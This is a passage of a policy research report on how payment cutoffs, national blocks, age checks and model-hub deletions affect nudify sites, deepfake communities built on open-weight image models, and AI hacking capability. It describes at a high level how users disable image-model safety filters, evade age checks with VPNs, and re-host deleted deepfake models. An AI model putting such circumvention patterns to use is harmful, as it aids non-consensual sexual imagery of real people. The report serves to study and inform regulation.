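Customers can still pay by card when a website takes cryptocurrency, because a cryptocurrency firm can accept the card payment and pass the money to the website as cryptocurrency. The customer's bank may then see a purchase of cryptocurrency rather than a payment for a fake nude. But the website still depends on the firm, which can refuse to serve it or the customer.

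Other services lie about what they are selling. Bellingcat's *Behind a Secretive Global Network of Non-Consensual Deepfake Pornography* (2024) found that one nudify service disguised its sales as downloadable gaming content on G2A, an online marketplace. G2A suspended the sellers and said it was reporting them to the authorities. The service evidently valued mainstream payments enough to lie to get them, which suggests that losing them would hurt its business.

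Nobody has yet tested how much losing payment services would hurt the nudify industry as a whole. Ten of the most popular nudify sites received more than 10 million visits in October 2025, 4% more than six months earlier. Indicator attributes this steady traffic partly to the technology companies that still serve the sites. That is plausible, but only a coordinated withdrawal by those companies would show how much of the traffic depends on them.

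### What a public ledger reveals

Bitcoin and many other cryptocurrencies record each payment on a public ledger. Anyone can see the amount, the time, and the addresses that sent and received the money. The ledger does not include names, but investigators can often find them through services that exchange cryptocurrency for ordinary money. For example, if a donor bought the coins on an exchange that checks its customers' identity, the police can ask the exchange who owned the account.

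Banks can stop a card payment to a forum but not a Bitcoin donation. However, Bitcoin transactions are recorded publicly, so researchers and foreign police can see donations as they arrive without asking anyone's permission, and the record remains after the forum closes. Bank records are private, and police in another country may need months to obtain them.

Researchers could use such records to study the donation addresses that Han and colleagues collected from MrDeepfakes. The payments to each address would show roughly how much the site's uploaders earned and when, and whether a few donors provided most of the money.

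Totals of a site's cryptocurrency income can be too low or too high. A site that creates a new address for each customer will seem to earn less than it does, while an owner who moves money between their own addresses can make the site's income look larger. A rich donor who uses ten addresses looks like ten people, which makes the income seem less concentrated than it is. Some cryptocurrencies also hide the amounts and addresses.

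Companies still control some cryptocurrencies. Stablecoins are designed to hold the value of an ordinary currency, usually the dollar, and the firms that issue the main ones can freeze coins at a particular address. A site that switches from card payments to these stablecoins therefore still depends on a company that can freeze its funds.

### Why a volunteer forum has less to lose

Cutting off payment services works best against a business that has to pay wages, suppliers and promoters. Civitai still had 13,800 buyers in September 2025 but said it was struggling to survive. A text forum run by volunteers might need only a few hundred dollars a month. Even if protection against attacks cost it $1,000 a month, twenty members giving $50 each could cover that, or the owner could. Committed members are also the most likely to put up with the inconvenience of cryptocurrency.

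Such a forum therefore loses little when payment firms refuse it, and gains little protection from switching to cryptocurrency, because it hardly depended on those firms before. The same is true of people who share tools for free. Medeiros and colleagues found links to 54 commercial nudify apps on Reddit, where many of the posts were promotional. On 4chan, members instead gave each other 156 small add-on files that adapt image models to imitate particular celebrities. Payment firms could hurt the apps' owners by refusing them service, but the 4chan members were not selling their files.

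### Did a regulator cause any of these switches?

No documented switch to cryptocurrency followed action by Ofcom or eSafety. Civitai switched after its payment processor made a private decision to end its card payments, two months before the site withdrew from the UK.

New laws may still have had an indirect effect. Civitai cited them when it banned models of real people, and they may also have made payment firms more cautious. But an order against a payment firm under the UK Act would give a foreign site little reason to abandon cards altogether, because it could still charge customers outside the UK. The site would have a reason to switch to cryptocurrency if the firm found it simpler to drop the site worldwide.

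## How well do national blocks work, and would stronger ones work better?

National blocks keep out casual visitors, but determined ones often get in or go elsewhere. In the best-measured recent case, US restrictions on pornography sites ended only about a fifth of the adult viewing they affected. Blocks on pirate sites in Britain were more effective when they covered dozens of sites at once. Ofcom wants powers that would make its blocks quicker to obtain and harder for an operator to undo, but people could still switch to unblocked sites.

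### Three kinds of block

| Block | Who carries it out | Whom it stops | Whom it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geoblock | The site's operator | Visitors who appear to be in the country | VPN users, and everyone if the operator lifts it |
| Internet provider block | Internet providers, usually under a court order | Customers of those providers, whatever the operator wants | VPN users, customers of other providers and visitors to new mirror sites |
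| Removal from search results | Search engines | People who do not know the site's address | People who already know it or hear of it elsewhere |

No British court appears to have ordered internet providers to block a site under the Online Safety Act. The suicide forum came closest. Linklaters' *The UK's Online Safety Act heats up* (2026) noted that the forum's deadline to comply passed without a public update, and its improved geoblock then ruled out an order. Reed Smith's *UK Online Safety Act 2023*, a law firm's log of developments, lists fines, provisional decisions and new investigations in September and October 2026, but no blocking order.

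The evidence on how well blocks work therefore comes from age checks, geoblocks and copyright cases. A visitor who refuses an age check has similar choices to one who is blocked: give up, use a VPN or find another site.

### VPN use after July 2025

Many British pornography sites introduced age checks around 25 July 2025, when the Act's child-protection duties took effect. According to Ofcom's *Report on the use of age assurance* (2026), about 1.2 million people a day used VPN apps in the UK before that date. Its latest estimate is 2.2 million.

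This replaces Ofcom's earlier finding that VPN use had fallen back. BMG Research's *Children's circumvention behaviours online* (2026), a survey for the British government, repeats the older figures of a peak of about 1.5 million daily users and a fall to 900,000 by November. The two sets of figures come from different data suppliers. The new ones are estimates for phone and tablet apps, so they leave out VPNs on computers. They also don't measure why people used a VPN, and some of the extra million may have wanted privacy or foreign television.

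VPN downloads rose by more than VPN use. Compare the Cloud's *UK age verification law drove VPN downloads above 800,000 a month* reports, citing data from the website Cybernews, that British VPN downloads were over two million in August 2025 and close to 800,000 a month by April 2026. The August figure alone is twice the lasting rise in daily users. One person can download several apps, or try one and delete it, so downloads overstate how many people have started using a VPN.

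Search data are an even less direct measure. *Age verification and public adaptation*, a study of American state laws, found that after age checks became compulsory, searches for VPNs rose 23.6% and searches for a large pornography site that ignored the laws rose 48.1%. These figures show that people were looking for ways to keep watching, but not how many succeeded.

### Traffic to sites with and without checks

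Ofcom also used Similarweb estimates to examine traffic to about 21,000 adult sites. Daily UK visitors fell by roughly a third after the checks began. In a smaller group of 58 pornography sites, visitor numbers fell sharply at those that introduced checks in July, while traffic to those that never did stayed broadly stable. Traffic grew at ten of the 17 sites without checks, and one of them went from nearly 10,000 daily visitors to around 25,000.

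Some people evidently switched, but the total would not have fallen by a third if everyone had. The estimates miss people who turned on a VPN before opening a site, so some of the lost visitors were probably still watching. In a survey by the Lucy Faithfull Foundation, a charity that works to prevent child sexual abuse, 47% of the adults surveyed said they had cut down on pornography since the checks began, which suggests that part of the fall was real.

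By June 2026, 64 of the 100 most popular pornography sites in Britain had age checks and another ten blocked British visitors. The other 26 were open to anyone. All of the top ten had checks, but the number with checks in the top 100 had been falling since January because sites without them were becoming more popular.

Age checks cost a site much more in lost visitors than in fees. The companies that gave Ofcom figures typically paid about 6p per check, but a free site loses advertising income with every visitor who leaves, and some of that income goes to any rivals without checks. Enforcement against only a few sites therefore gives the others a reason not to add checks. Ofcom has tried to counter this by investigating sites that are growing because they have no checks. By July 2026 it had investigated the providers of 88 adult services, and 73% of those services had since introduced checks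 or blocked British visitors.

### Where the blocked hours went

American data are clearer because researchers could follow the same people before and after a restriction. Since 2023, twenty-five states have passed laws requiring pornography sites to check visitors' ages. Pornhub, the largest site, blocked all visitors from most of those states instead of checking ages, while the second and third largest sites ignored the laws.

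Brown, Davis and Pope (2026), in *Can Online Activity Be Regulated?*, used browsing records from a changing panel of about 550,000 American adults. The records kept each device's home location fixed, so the researchers could still see a person in Texas visiting a blocked site through a VPN. They compared changes in states where restrictions had begun with changes in states where they had not, and found the following:

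| Time on the 25 largest sites before the restrictions | Hours in every 100 |
|---|---|
| On sites that never restricted access | 50 |
| On restricted sites, and continued through a VPN | 30 |
| On restricted sites, and moved to unrestricted ones | 10 |
| On restricted sites, and ended | 10 |

The restrictions thus affected 50 hours and ended ten of them. VPN viewing still takes place on the original site, so time there fell by only 20 hours, half of which moved elsewhere:

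$$\text{displacement share} = \frac{10}{50 - 30} = 50\%$$

Traffic data that place visitors by their apparent location would instead show the restricted sites losing all 50 hours in those states and other sites gaining ten. The displacement share would appear to be 20%, and the net reduction would look four times as large as it was. A regulator that judges a geoblock by the fall in visits from its own country will make the same mistake.

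The study's data did not include private browsing, and 87% of the devices were desktop computers, although people watch most pornography on phones. The effects were stable for several weeks, but that is too short a period to show whether people eventually lost interest or gave up their VPNs.

### Why blocking many sites does more than blocking one

In the American study, Brown and colleagues found no meaningful move to sites outside the top 25, even though their data covered more than 200,000 others. Two of the three largest sites were still open, so few people needed to search for an obscure one.

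Piracy research shows that blocks can work better when they also cover the obvious alternatives. Brett Danaher and colleagues studied three rounds of British court orders that made internet providers block pirate sites. The 2012 order covered only the Pirate Bay and barely changed how much people used legal services. The site's users turned to other pirate sites, mirror sites or VPNs. People used paid services such as Netflix more after later orders covered 19 sites in 2013 and 53 in 2014.

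The group's *Website Blocking Revisited* (2016) found that the 2014 orders cut visits to the blocked sites by 90%, with no rise in visits to pirate sites that remained open. Total piracy among people affected by the blocks fell by 22%, and visits to paid streaming services rose by 6%.

The likely explanation is the effort of finding a substitute. Users of a single blocked site probably know another. When dozens are blocked at once, they have to look for unfamiliar sites, find out which ones work and risk viruses, so some decide it is easier to pay for Netflix.

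That is only partly encouraging for online safety regulators. Someone who gives up pirated films can watch the same films legally, but sexual deepfakes of a classmate have no legal substitute, so more people might keep searching for them. Forum members also value one another's company, so the committed ones have more reason than film viewers to use a VPN or follow the group elsewhere.

### Children and search engines

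The American panel contained only adults, and children may respond differently. Ofcom's *Children’s Passive Online Measurement* (2026) tracked the devices of 701 British children aged 8 to 14 for a month each between October 2025 and March 2026. Fifty-four of the children (8%) visited a pornography site. About half of those 54 visited only sites with age checks, while 26 visited at least one without them.

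The children visited 257 sites between them, of which 118 had age checks, 18 blocked British visitors and 121 were open. Nearly nine in ten visits lasted less than 30 seconds. Ofcom thinks many of the children were moving quickly from site to site, looking for one they could get into.

Only five children visited pornography sites in both this study and an earlier one, which took place before Pornhub introduced age checks. Their visits to Pornhub fell from 122 to eight. But one 14-year-old boy who had used only Pornhub in the earlier study visited 25 sites in this one, and his total time rose from 26 minutes to about an hour. He spent nearly half that hour on one site without checks. His case shows that an age check on one site can fail to reduce a child's total viewing, but five children are too few to show how often this happens. Ofcom changed its methods between the studies, so it could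 not compare the full samples.

The tracking also missed some VPN use, because turning on a VPN on an iPhone or iPad switched off the tracker. Surveys help fill this gap. BMG Research questioned 2,299 children aged 11 to 17 in May 2026, and 10% said they had got round an age check by changing their apparent location. 37% said they had chosen a website, app or game because it had no age check. These answers cover everything from pornography to games with a simple tick box. In a separate Ofcom survey, 5% of children said they had used a VPN in the previous six months to reach content or features meant for older people. Children may be reluctant to admit this, so the true figures could be higher.

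If children mostly avoid checks by choosing another site, search engines matter a great deal. In the tracking study, 62% of the children who visited pornography sites had gone to one straight from a search engine at least once. Ofcom tested Google in May 2026 and Bing in June, without logging in. For general pornography searches, 33% of Google's first-page results and 54% of Bing's led to sites with neither age checks nor a UK block. Ofcom warns against comparing the two figures because it tested the search engines differently.

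Ofcom published further research on traditional and AI search in October 2026. Reed Smith reports that 20.3% of searches for pornography returned links to sites with no apparent age checks or UK block, as did 29.8% of searches for gore. Ofcom tested the interfaces that search and AI companies offer to software developers, not the products the public uses, so the research does not directly measure what children see. These are percentages of searches, whereas the 33% and 54% are percentages of individual results.

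Google and Bing apply stricter settings to users they infer to be children, and have agreed to work with Ofcom on making unprotected pornography sites harder to find. Removing these sites from search results would make substitutes harder to find across the whole market, much as the large piracy blocks did. Adults who know the sites' addresses could still visit them.

### What Ofcom wants to change

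In Ofcom's October 2026 letter to a House of Lords committee, its online safety director, Oliver Griffiths (2026), suggested several changes to business disruption measures. Four of them address failures in cases Ofcom has already pursued:

| Proposal | Failure it addresses | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Allow orders without a continuing breach | A site can escape an order by geoblocking the UK, then reopen | VPN users can still get in |
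| Allow orders for an unpaid fine alone | Ofcom has collected less than 2% of the money it has imposed in fines | Little threat to a site that has already given up British visitors |
| Lower the threshold for interim orders | An interim order needs almost as much evidence as a full one | A court may block a site that turns out to be lawful |
| Confirm that orders can extend to mirror sites | Blocking one address leaves copies open | Ofcom still has to find each copy |

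A court order that did not require a continuing breach would have applied to the suicide forum, whose operator geoblocked British visitors but can readmit them at any time. The main benefits would be a permanent block that the operator could not lift and the power to cover mirror sites like the one Samaritans found. The order would not keep out many more people, because VPN users can get past either kind of block.

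Orders for unpaid fines would mainly pressure sites that still want British customers. Griffiths wants them to cover sites that have since complied, for example by adding age checks. Blocking such a site would encourage other sites to pay their fines, but it might send its users to a site with no checks. An order against its British payments or advertising would be less likely to do that than a full block.

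The lower interim threshold would let Ofcom apply in urgent cases if it had grounds to suspect a breach and there was a risk of serious harm to the public interest. Griffiths concedes that any court-led process will still be fairly slow, so he also suggests letting Ofcom itself order providers to take interim action in urgent cases. That could work with a large company, but an operator that ignores Ofcom's fines would probably ignore its interim orders too.

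In other fields, British courts already allow blocks to cover new copies of a blocked site. In October 2025 the drug company Novo Nordisk obtained an order requiring six internet providers to block websites selling counterfeit medicines. A judge extended it in June 2026 so that the company could add further sites without returning to court each time, according to Solicitors Journal's *Novo Nordisk v BT and others*. Ofcom wants Parliament to state clearly that the regulator can get similar "dynamic orders" and when it may add sites to them.

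Ofcom could make more use of its existing powers against sites that stay open to British visitors and keep breaking the law. The 26 leading pornography sites without age checks look like possible targets. The piracy evidence suggests that blocking many of them at once would do more to change what people watch than stronger orders against sites that have already withdrawn.

### Mistaken blocking in Spain and Italy

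Spain shows how a blocking system can go wrong. LaLiga, the top football league, won a court order in December 2024 to stop illegal broadcasts of its matches. According to a technology trade association quoted in Techdirt's *Proton stories*, LaLiga has since chosen which internet addresses providers should block, with no court checking each addition. The association says the blocks have cut off tens of thousands of legitimate websites, including payment services. Some people could not reach Madrid's public health website for a weekend in December 2025.

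Mistakes like these happen easily because many unrelated websites can share one IP address. A provider that blocks the address to stop one pirate broadcast also blocks the other sites that use it.

The trade association represents companies that dislike such orders, and Techdirt is a long-standing critic of copyright enforcement. But the Spanish government has acknowledged that the blocks significantly affected legitimate sites. Techdirt reports that Italy's blocking system, Piracy Shield, has also blocked innocent sites and made it hard for them to appeal.

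Supporters of Ofcom's proposals can reply that a British court would have to approve each order and consider the rights of everyone affected. Orders could also target domain names, which usually belong to one site, instead of shared numerical addresses. These are good answers for an ordinary order but weaker for a dynamic one, because Ofcom could add sites without a judge reviewing them. The usual remedy is to publish the list so that outsiders can spot mistakes, but a public list of suicide forums would also help people find them. Giving an independent reviewer access to the full list and site owners a fast appeal would avoid that problem.

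### Weaker safeguards for speech

Blocking a forum cuts off access to its lawful posts too, and under the proposed interim threshold this could happen on suspicion alone. In his critique of the Act, Smith warns against giving Ofcom a "litigation-proof cudgel" to use on any company that displeases it. He argues that people must be able to predict what the law requires of them, and that users have rights to free expression separate from the platform's.

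Whether the risk of wrongful blocking is acceptable depends on the site. If coroners have linked a forum to several deaths, acting sooner may justify the risk of blocking it wrongly for a few weeks. The case for acting sooner is much weaker for a large general forum that has missed a deadline for a risk assessment. Parliament could reserve the lower threshold for immediate threats to life or similarly serious harm.

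Restricting VPNs would raise broader objections. In February 2026 the government said it intended to limit their use by under-16s. Big Brother Watch's *Response to government plans to limit children’s access to VPNs* (2026) argued that this could work only if VPN companies checked every user's age. People would then have to show identification or scan their faces to use a tool they had chosen for privacy. *Assessing Age Assurance Technologies* (2026) adds that employees commonly use VPNs to reach work systems, and concludes that restrictions would severely limit access to information and online anonymity. In July the government decided not to ban VPNs and to make platforms responsible for stopping people from getting round age checks, according to Biometric Update's *UK won’t ban VPNs*.

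### Harmless forums

Because of the Act, people have also lost communities that nobody was trying to remove. The operator of LFGSS, a London cycling forum, announced plans to close it on the day before the illegal-content duties took effect. Techdirt's *Death Of A Forum* reports that the operator ran the software behind about 300 small communities, with a combined total of around 275,000 monthly users, and expected to shut them all. Donations came to a few hundred pounds a month, and the operator feared legal costs in the tens of thousands, personal liability, and malicious complaints from people banned from the forums.

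Ofcom had not accused the forum of anything, and the targets Ofcom chose early on suggest that the operator overestimated the danger. But nobody could have known that in advance, and closing the forum avoided all the risk.

Ofcom's blocking proposals would not add to a small forum's duties. Most of the burden comes from assessing risks and keeping records, so exempting small low-risk forums would help them more than limiting Ofcom's power to block. An exemption based on size alone would also cover the suicide forum, so the exemption would have to depend on risk as well.

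Nobody seems to have counted how many of the 300 communities closed, moved to another host or regrouped on a large platform such as Facebook. Their members may have found replacements more easily than the users of a blocked site, since they were free to advertise the new address. But a cycling club may lose its old posts and local contacts when it moves, even though its members did nothing wrong.

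## What keeps communities that misuse open-weight models going?

Communities that make sexual deepfakes with open-weight AI models can replace lost files fairly easily. They probably find it harder to replace the people who make the images and teach others, though the evidence for this is weaker. Blocking a website does not affect models that people have already downloaded.

### Why a downloaded model keeps working

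An AI image model is essentially a large set of numbers, called weights, that software uses to turn a description into a picture. Some companies keep the weights on their own servers, so every request passes through the company, which can refuse it, ban the customer or withdraw the model. Other companies publish the weights, which makes the model open-weight. Anyone can then download the model and run it on their own computer, even offline, and the developer cannot see what they make or switch the model off.

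People can also fine-tune a downloaded model by training it further on pictures of a particular subject or style. Most of the resulting variants are small add-on files used alongside the original model, so they are quick to make and easy to share. Across eight hubs, Wang, Xu and Lin (2026), in *Monet*, found 23,947 image models whose makers advertised them for purposes the hubs prohibit or restrict. About 95% were add-ons. Most were for sexual content or copyrighted characters, and only 935 were for depicting real people.

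Developers can release an open model with a filter that checks finished images, but users can remove the filter. Of the 1,141 full models that Wang and colleagues collected, only 45 included the most widely available filter, and eight of those came with instructions for disabling it.

### Variants that depict real people

*Deepfakes on Demand* counted nearly 35,000 deepfake variants that were on Civitai by the end of 2024, before the site banned them. The researchers also checked 2,083 variants by hand, taken from Civitai and Hugging Face, another large hub, and found that 96% depicted women. Some makers needed only 20 photographs of their subject. Uploaders had labelled the Civitai variants "celebrity", but one depicted a woman with fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers.

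On Civitai, 2,804 accounts had uploaded these variants. One account uploaded 975, while almost half uploaded just one each. Tips for all the variants came to about $1,500, or roughly 50 cents per uploader, so few people can have made them for the tips. Some may have earned more by selling images or custom models elsewhere.

Newer tools often don't need a model variant trained to depict a particular person. Cui, Wu and Zhang (2026), in *From Celebrities to Anyone*, studied 4chan's adult request board for six weeks in early 2026. They identified 24,105 sexual deepfakes and found that a single photograph could now be enough to make one. About 56% of the deepfakes depicted people who were not celebrities, although the software that made this distinction was only 88% accurate in a test.

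A hub can achieve only a limited amount by deleting models of named people. The image model for which members shared the most add-ons accounted for 36% of the fully synthetic images of celebrities but only 18% of those of other people. Deleting celebrity add-ons therefore probably helps actresses more than classmates and colleagues, whom a user can target with a general model and one picture.

### Civitai's restrictions

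Civitai's old rules banned sexual images of real people on the site, but allowed models that people could download and use to make such images. Users could also offer rewards, called "bounties", for models of particular people. 404 Media's *Giant AI Platform Introduces ‘Bounties’ for Deepfakes of Real People* found at least one bounty for a model of a private person with no significant public presence online. Civitai therefore connected people who wanted a model with people who could make one, as well as storing files.

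In April 2025, Civitai stopped people from earning money from content that depicted real people and made that content harder to find, 404 Media reported in *Payment Processors Force AI Site Civitai to Remove Incest and Diapers*. Civitai banned models of real people that May and then deleted at least 50,000 of them, according to a count by University of Zurich researchers Laura Wagner and Eva Cetinic that 404 Media reported.

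When Civitai withdrew from the UK that July, it blamed the Online Safety Act's "biometric age checks, complex legal risk assessments, and personal liability for staff" in a notice to British visitors, reproduced in *Civitai, a popular platform for hosting AI-generated images and a model repository*. The block probably did little to reduce deepfakes of celebrities, because Civitai had already banned the models made for them. It may have kept some British newcomers away from the general sexual models that remained, but it also shut out people who used the site for ordinary art or software work. In *Civitai Blocking Access to the United Kingdom*, a post on the technology site Slashdot, Shakes Fist complained that a government hoping to make Britain a software powerhouse had deprived it of one of the world's largest AI resources. It is unknown how many British users turned to a VPN or another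 hub.

### How many deleted models survived

Volunteers began organising on the chat service Discord to save Civitai's models before the May ban. Civitai then gave uploaders a short period before deleting the models, which gave the volunteers more time. Some copies they uploaded to Hugging Face stayed there for nearly five months despite repeated removal requests, according to *Video Deepfake Abuse* (2025).

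Three counts give very different impressions of how many deleted models survive:

| Source | What it counted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 404 Media | Deleted Civitai models of real people that were back on Hugging Face by July 2025 | Over 5,000, against at least 50,000 deleted |
| Wang and colleagues | Harmful models in an online archive that Civitai had banned | 997 of 8,318 (12%) |
| Cui and colleagues | Sexual models that 4chan members shared through one archive and that the original host had deleted at least once | 63% |

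Only the first compares surviving models with deleted ones, and it suggests that about a tenth of the deleted models were back within two months. That is a minimum, because it covers only one hub and volunteers were still uploading. If volunteers saved the most popular models first, as they may have, those models could still meet far more than a tenth of the demand.

The 63% figure does not mean that most deleted models survive. Cui and colleagues counted only links that still worked, so they left out models that had disappeared completely. Members also have more reason to link to an archive when the original has gone.

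Wang and colleagues also found a burst of copying to the archive on 24 April 2025, the day after Civitai tightened its rules. Few makers seem to have left Civitai, although the researchers call the burst a migration. Civitai remained the main place to publish, and people uploaded 451 new harmful models there in April and 446 in May.

The archive depends on other companies to store the model files it lists and links to. Wang and colleagues traced 3,820 of its backup files on Hugging Face to 424 accounts. Hugging Face could therefore remove many copies by acting against those accounts, although their owners could open new ones.

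Civitai's ban caused some inconvenience. In July 2025 a 4chan member wrote that people now had to make new models privately, and asked for models of two celebrities, having failed to find any. Medeiros and colleagues, who recorded this post, also saw mentions of models and other resources rise briefly in July and August, which they call "possible displacement". Their data begin in June, after the ban, so the rise cannot be compared with pre-ban levels.

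### What members share

Medeiros and colleagues studied a deepfake community on 4chan's random board and six Reddit forums about sexual AI content from 9 June to 21 November 2025. They read samples of posts to list roles, activities and resources. For 4chan, two researchers then labelled 400 posts by hand, and software used these to label all 282,154. In a check on 200 other posts, the software identified resources well but activities less reliably. The researchers did not look at any images.

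About 12% of the 4chan posts mentioned at least one resource. The main kinds were:

| Resource | Posts | Who supplies or stores it |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned add-ons | 13,834 | Model hubs, file-storage sites and file-sharing networks |
| Full models | 10,009 | Model hubs and AI companies |
| Wording for image requests | 6,209 | Other members |
| Software for running models | 4,088 | Software developers |
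| Hardware advice | 2,304 | Other members |
| Collections of pictures for training | 1,869 | File-storage sites |
| Written guides | 811 | Text-hosting sites and personal blogs |

Grok, which the company xAI runs on its own servers, accounted for 13% of model mentions, so not all of the models mentioned were open-weight. If open-weight models disappeared, some members could switch to a company's service, though the company could block them.

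Members also asked for finished images in 17,702 posts, but Medeiros and colleagues found that only 62 of these requests were met. Cui and colleagues, who studied a different board, the request board, and used a different method, found a much higher rate of 22.6%. They looked for the target's face anywhere in the same thread, so they could find images that weren't posted as direct replies, but they might also have counted images posted before the request. By either measure, most requests go unmet, which gives the people asking a reason to learn to make images themselves.

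Feedback was mostly encouraging, with members praising others' work in about 21,700 posts and criticising it in about 3,800. They were less positive about commercial nudify services, and 30% of reactions to links to those services were negative.

On Reddit, commercial services were much more prominent. Of the 1,543 people who mentioned a nudify app, two-thirds posted a referral link, which could earn them free credits. In October 2025, the operator of the most promoted app reserved the right to cancel those credits, and mentions of the app then fell sharply. Some users moved to other apps, but the fall suggests much of the promotion depended on the reward.

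### Are skilled makers hard to replace?

A few makers do much to keep these communities going. Cui and colleagues identified 61 people who each posted at least five deepfakes under a consistent name. This group posted about a fifth of the material, and one member posted 780 items. Members of the group also started the five threads with the most requests, and requests peaked when the most prolific member opened new threads.

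Losing such a maker would probably reduce output for a while. But the requests may have come from people who already wanted a deepfake and were waiting for someone able to make it, in which case some of them would ask another maker. The other four-fifths of the material came from people outside the group, most of them probably anonymous. Nobody knows whether they were a few prolific makers or thousands of occasional ones.

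The skill is also becoming more common. Almost half of Civitai's uploaders had made at least one variant without becoming regular contributors, and a technique that needs only one photograph takes less preparation than training a variant. Experienced makers may therefore affect how many images are made, and how good they are, more than whether people can make them at all.

### Teachers and meeting places

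Teaching may matter more than its share of posts suggests. Only 1.3% of the 4chan posts that Medeiros and colleagues studied gave instructions or guidance. But among the few members who used names, 71 took part in other ways before they began posting deepfakes, and 40 of those 71 had already interacted with a member who taught others.

That does not show that the teachers led members to become makers. Someone who posts often is likely to meet a teacher eventually, and the researchers do not report how many members who never made deepfakes had met one. If about 56% of them had too, contact with a teacher would not help predict who became a maker. The other 31 new makers had no recorded contact with a teacher, although they could have read guides or posted anonymously.

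Written guides are easier to replace than a person who answers questions. Many of the guides had disappeared by the time the researchers finished their paper, but when one member asked for a missing guide, another had saved it and posted a link. An experienced member can work out why a newcomer's attempt has failed, which isn't possible with a saved guide alone. Of the 61 makers that Cui and colleagues identified, 17 gave practical advice.

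A public meeting place lets newcomers find files and advice in one place. Each new 4chan thread repeated links to the same guides, so a newcomer only needed to find the thread. Regular members can move more easily because they can tell one another where to go. The 4chan community moved to another board on 21 November 2025, and posting on other sites did not fall after MrDeepfakes closed. Closing public meeting places could still reduce recruitment, as it seems to have done for the incel community that Reddit banned.

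Researchers could study what keeps these communities going by tracking how many newcomers start making deepfakes after a prominent teacher leaves or a public thread closes. If that number fell while the same files stayed available, the loss of the teacher or thread would be the likely cause.

### What members say about the law

Many members knew about the new laws but did not expect them to matter. In October 2025 one asked whether the American law had led to any arrests over posts. Another replied that it had not, and that people were still posting celebrity deepfakes every day. A British user wrote that the Online Safety Act covered only child abuse material and revenge porn, so AI pornography of celebrities was still legal. In fact, the Act had banned sharing deepfakes but not making them, as *Deepfakes on Demand* explains.

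The law affected where some people shared material. One member said a respected maker used only a file-sharing network because he was American. Others moved more extreme images to private groups on an encrypted messaging app, which one of them believed the law did not technically cover. These remarks come from a few posts, so they cannot show how common such moves were, but they suggest that legal risk can push activity out of researchers' sight without ending it.

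Medeiros and colleagues propose five changes:

1. Disrupt teaching by regulating requests for deepfake-making resources and their distribution, as well as the images.
2. Regulate payment firms, model hubs and file-storage services more strictly.
3. Make moderation more consistent across platforms.
4. Extend legal liability to people who request deepfakes, teach others or develop the tools.
5. Align laws between countries, so that people in lenient ones cannot fill the gaps.

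Targeting teachers by law is attractive if they are scarce, but it could punish innocent people. Cui and colleagues found links to two full guides in the threads they studied, and one was a general video-making tutorial unrelated to nudity. A law would need to distinguish the tutorial's author from someone who knowingly helps a user make a deepfake of a colleague.

Stricter rules for model hubs and file-storage services would matter more on 4chan than rules for payment firms, since members share files for free. Liability for people who request images would address demand, but it could be hard to enforce because more than 95% of the posts in the 4chan community were anonymous. Consistent moderation and matching laws would leave communities fewer places to move to, though a single uncooperative hub could still keep copies available. Medeiros and colleagues also warn that broader liability could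 lead to overly restrictive rules.

### Would the same be true of cybercrime?

None of these studies examined communities of hackers or fraudsters. Wang and colleagues came closest when they found 40 image models whose descriptions advertised a service for creating social media accounts in bulk and making money from their followers. The models were for pornography and deepfakes, so the sellers were using them to attract customers. This shows that the trade in bulk accounts can overlap with the trade in pornography and deepfake models, but not how much cybercriminals depend on open models.

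The finding about copies should also apply to open text models, because people can download them, run them without the developer, and modify them in similar ways. Wang and colleagues found software projects that combined sexual image models with text models that no longer had their usual safeguards.

The findings about people may not apply to fraud and other cybercrime. The picture is usually the goal for someone making deepfakes, but a fraudster who has generated a convincing message still has to reach victims, take their money and avoid being traced. Losing a model or a teacher might therefore matter less to a fraudster than losing stolen accounts or a way to move money. Cybercrime also has established sellers who can replace skilled people, as happened in the booter market after the police seizures.

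## What do these cases imply for regulating open-weight models?

Regulators can probably do the most to limit misuse of open-weight models by targeting developers before release and, after release, the hubs and apps that newcomers rely on. Nobody can recall a model that people have already downloaded. A change the developer makes before release reaches every copy, although a skilled user can sometimes undo it cheaply.

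### Five points of intervention

A developer fully controls a model only until it publishes the weights. Responsibility then spreads among hubs, hosting companies, people who adapt the model and companies that build apps on it, as *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) explains. Regulators can also act on payment and search firms, and on individual users. Each approach leaves some way out:

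| Point of intervention | What can move | Where to | Earlier finding that bears on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer, before release | Users who want the missing ability | A rival or older model, or a retrained copy | Smaller booters replaced many that the police had seized |
| Model hub | Model files | Other hubs, archives and private groups | At least a tenth of the models of real people that Civitai deleted were on Hugging Face within two months |
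| Hosted app | Customers | Rival apps, or a model run at home | One nudify service gained Australian visitors over the months when three others withdrew |
| Payment and search firms | Payments and visitors | Cryptocurrency, disguised card payments, apps people already know | Civitai had 53% fewer buyers after losing card payments |
| Individual user | Making and sharing images | Private groups | Some 4chan members moved extreme images to an encrypted app |

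### Moonshot's removal of hacking material

In October 2026, the Chinese developer Moonshot AI announced an open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, and said it had removed material about cyberattacks from the model's training. The company did not want to publish weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026).

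Moonshot measured the effect by comparing the released model with a version trained without the cuts. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, describes the test. Each task concerned a recently disclosed flaw in real software, such as the Linux operating system, and the model had three attempts to write an attack that worked. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives the scores:

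| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, without the cuts | 90.5% |

The cuts doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%. But they removed only about a sixth of the 57-point improvement over K3, so the released model is still far better at hacking than the one it replaced. UK AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports tests by a British government institute on simulated computer networks. On three of the networks, K3.1 Pro did about as well as a closed model Anthropic had released in June.

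The effect was modest partly because Moonshot kept the general coding tasks. Someone who understands a program well enough to repair it already has much of the knowledge needed to attack it, and the same is probably true of a model. According to Maier, Moonshot traced the hacking ability to security material scattered through general training data and to security exercises in reinforcement learning, a later stage in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. Moonshot removed both, but its *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the new model as K3 with further training, so the cuts could not erase what K3 had already learned.

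A geoblock leaves the material behind it unchanged. Moonshot's change is in the weights, so copying the file to an American hub, a Chinese hub or a memory stick does not restore the ability, and nobody has to keep enforcing the restriction.

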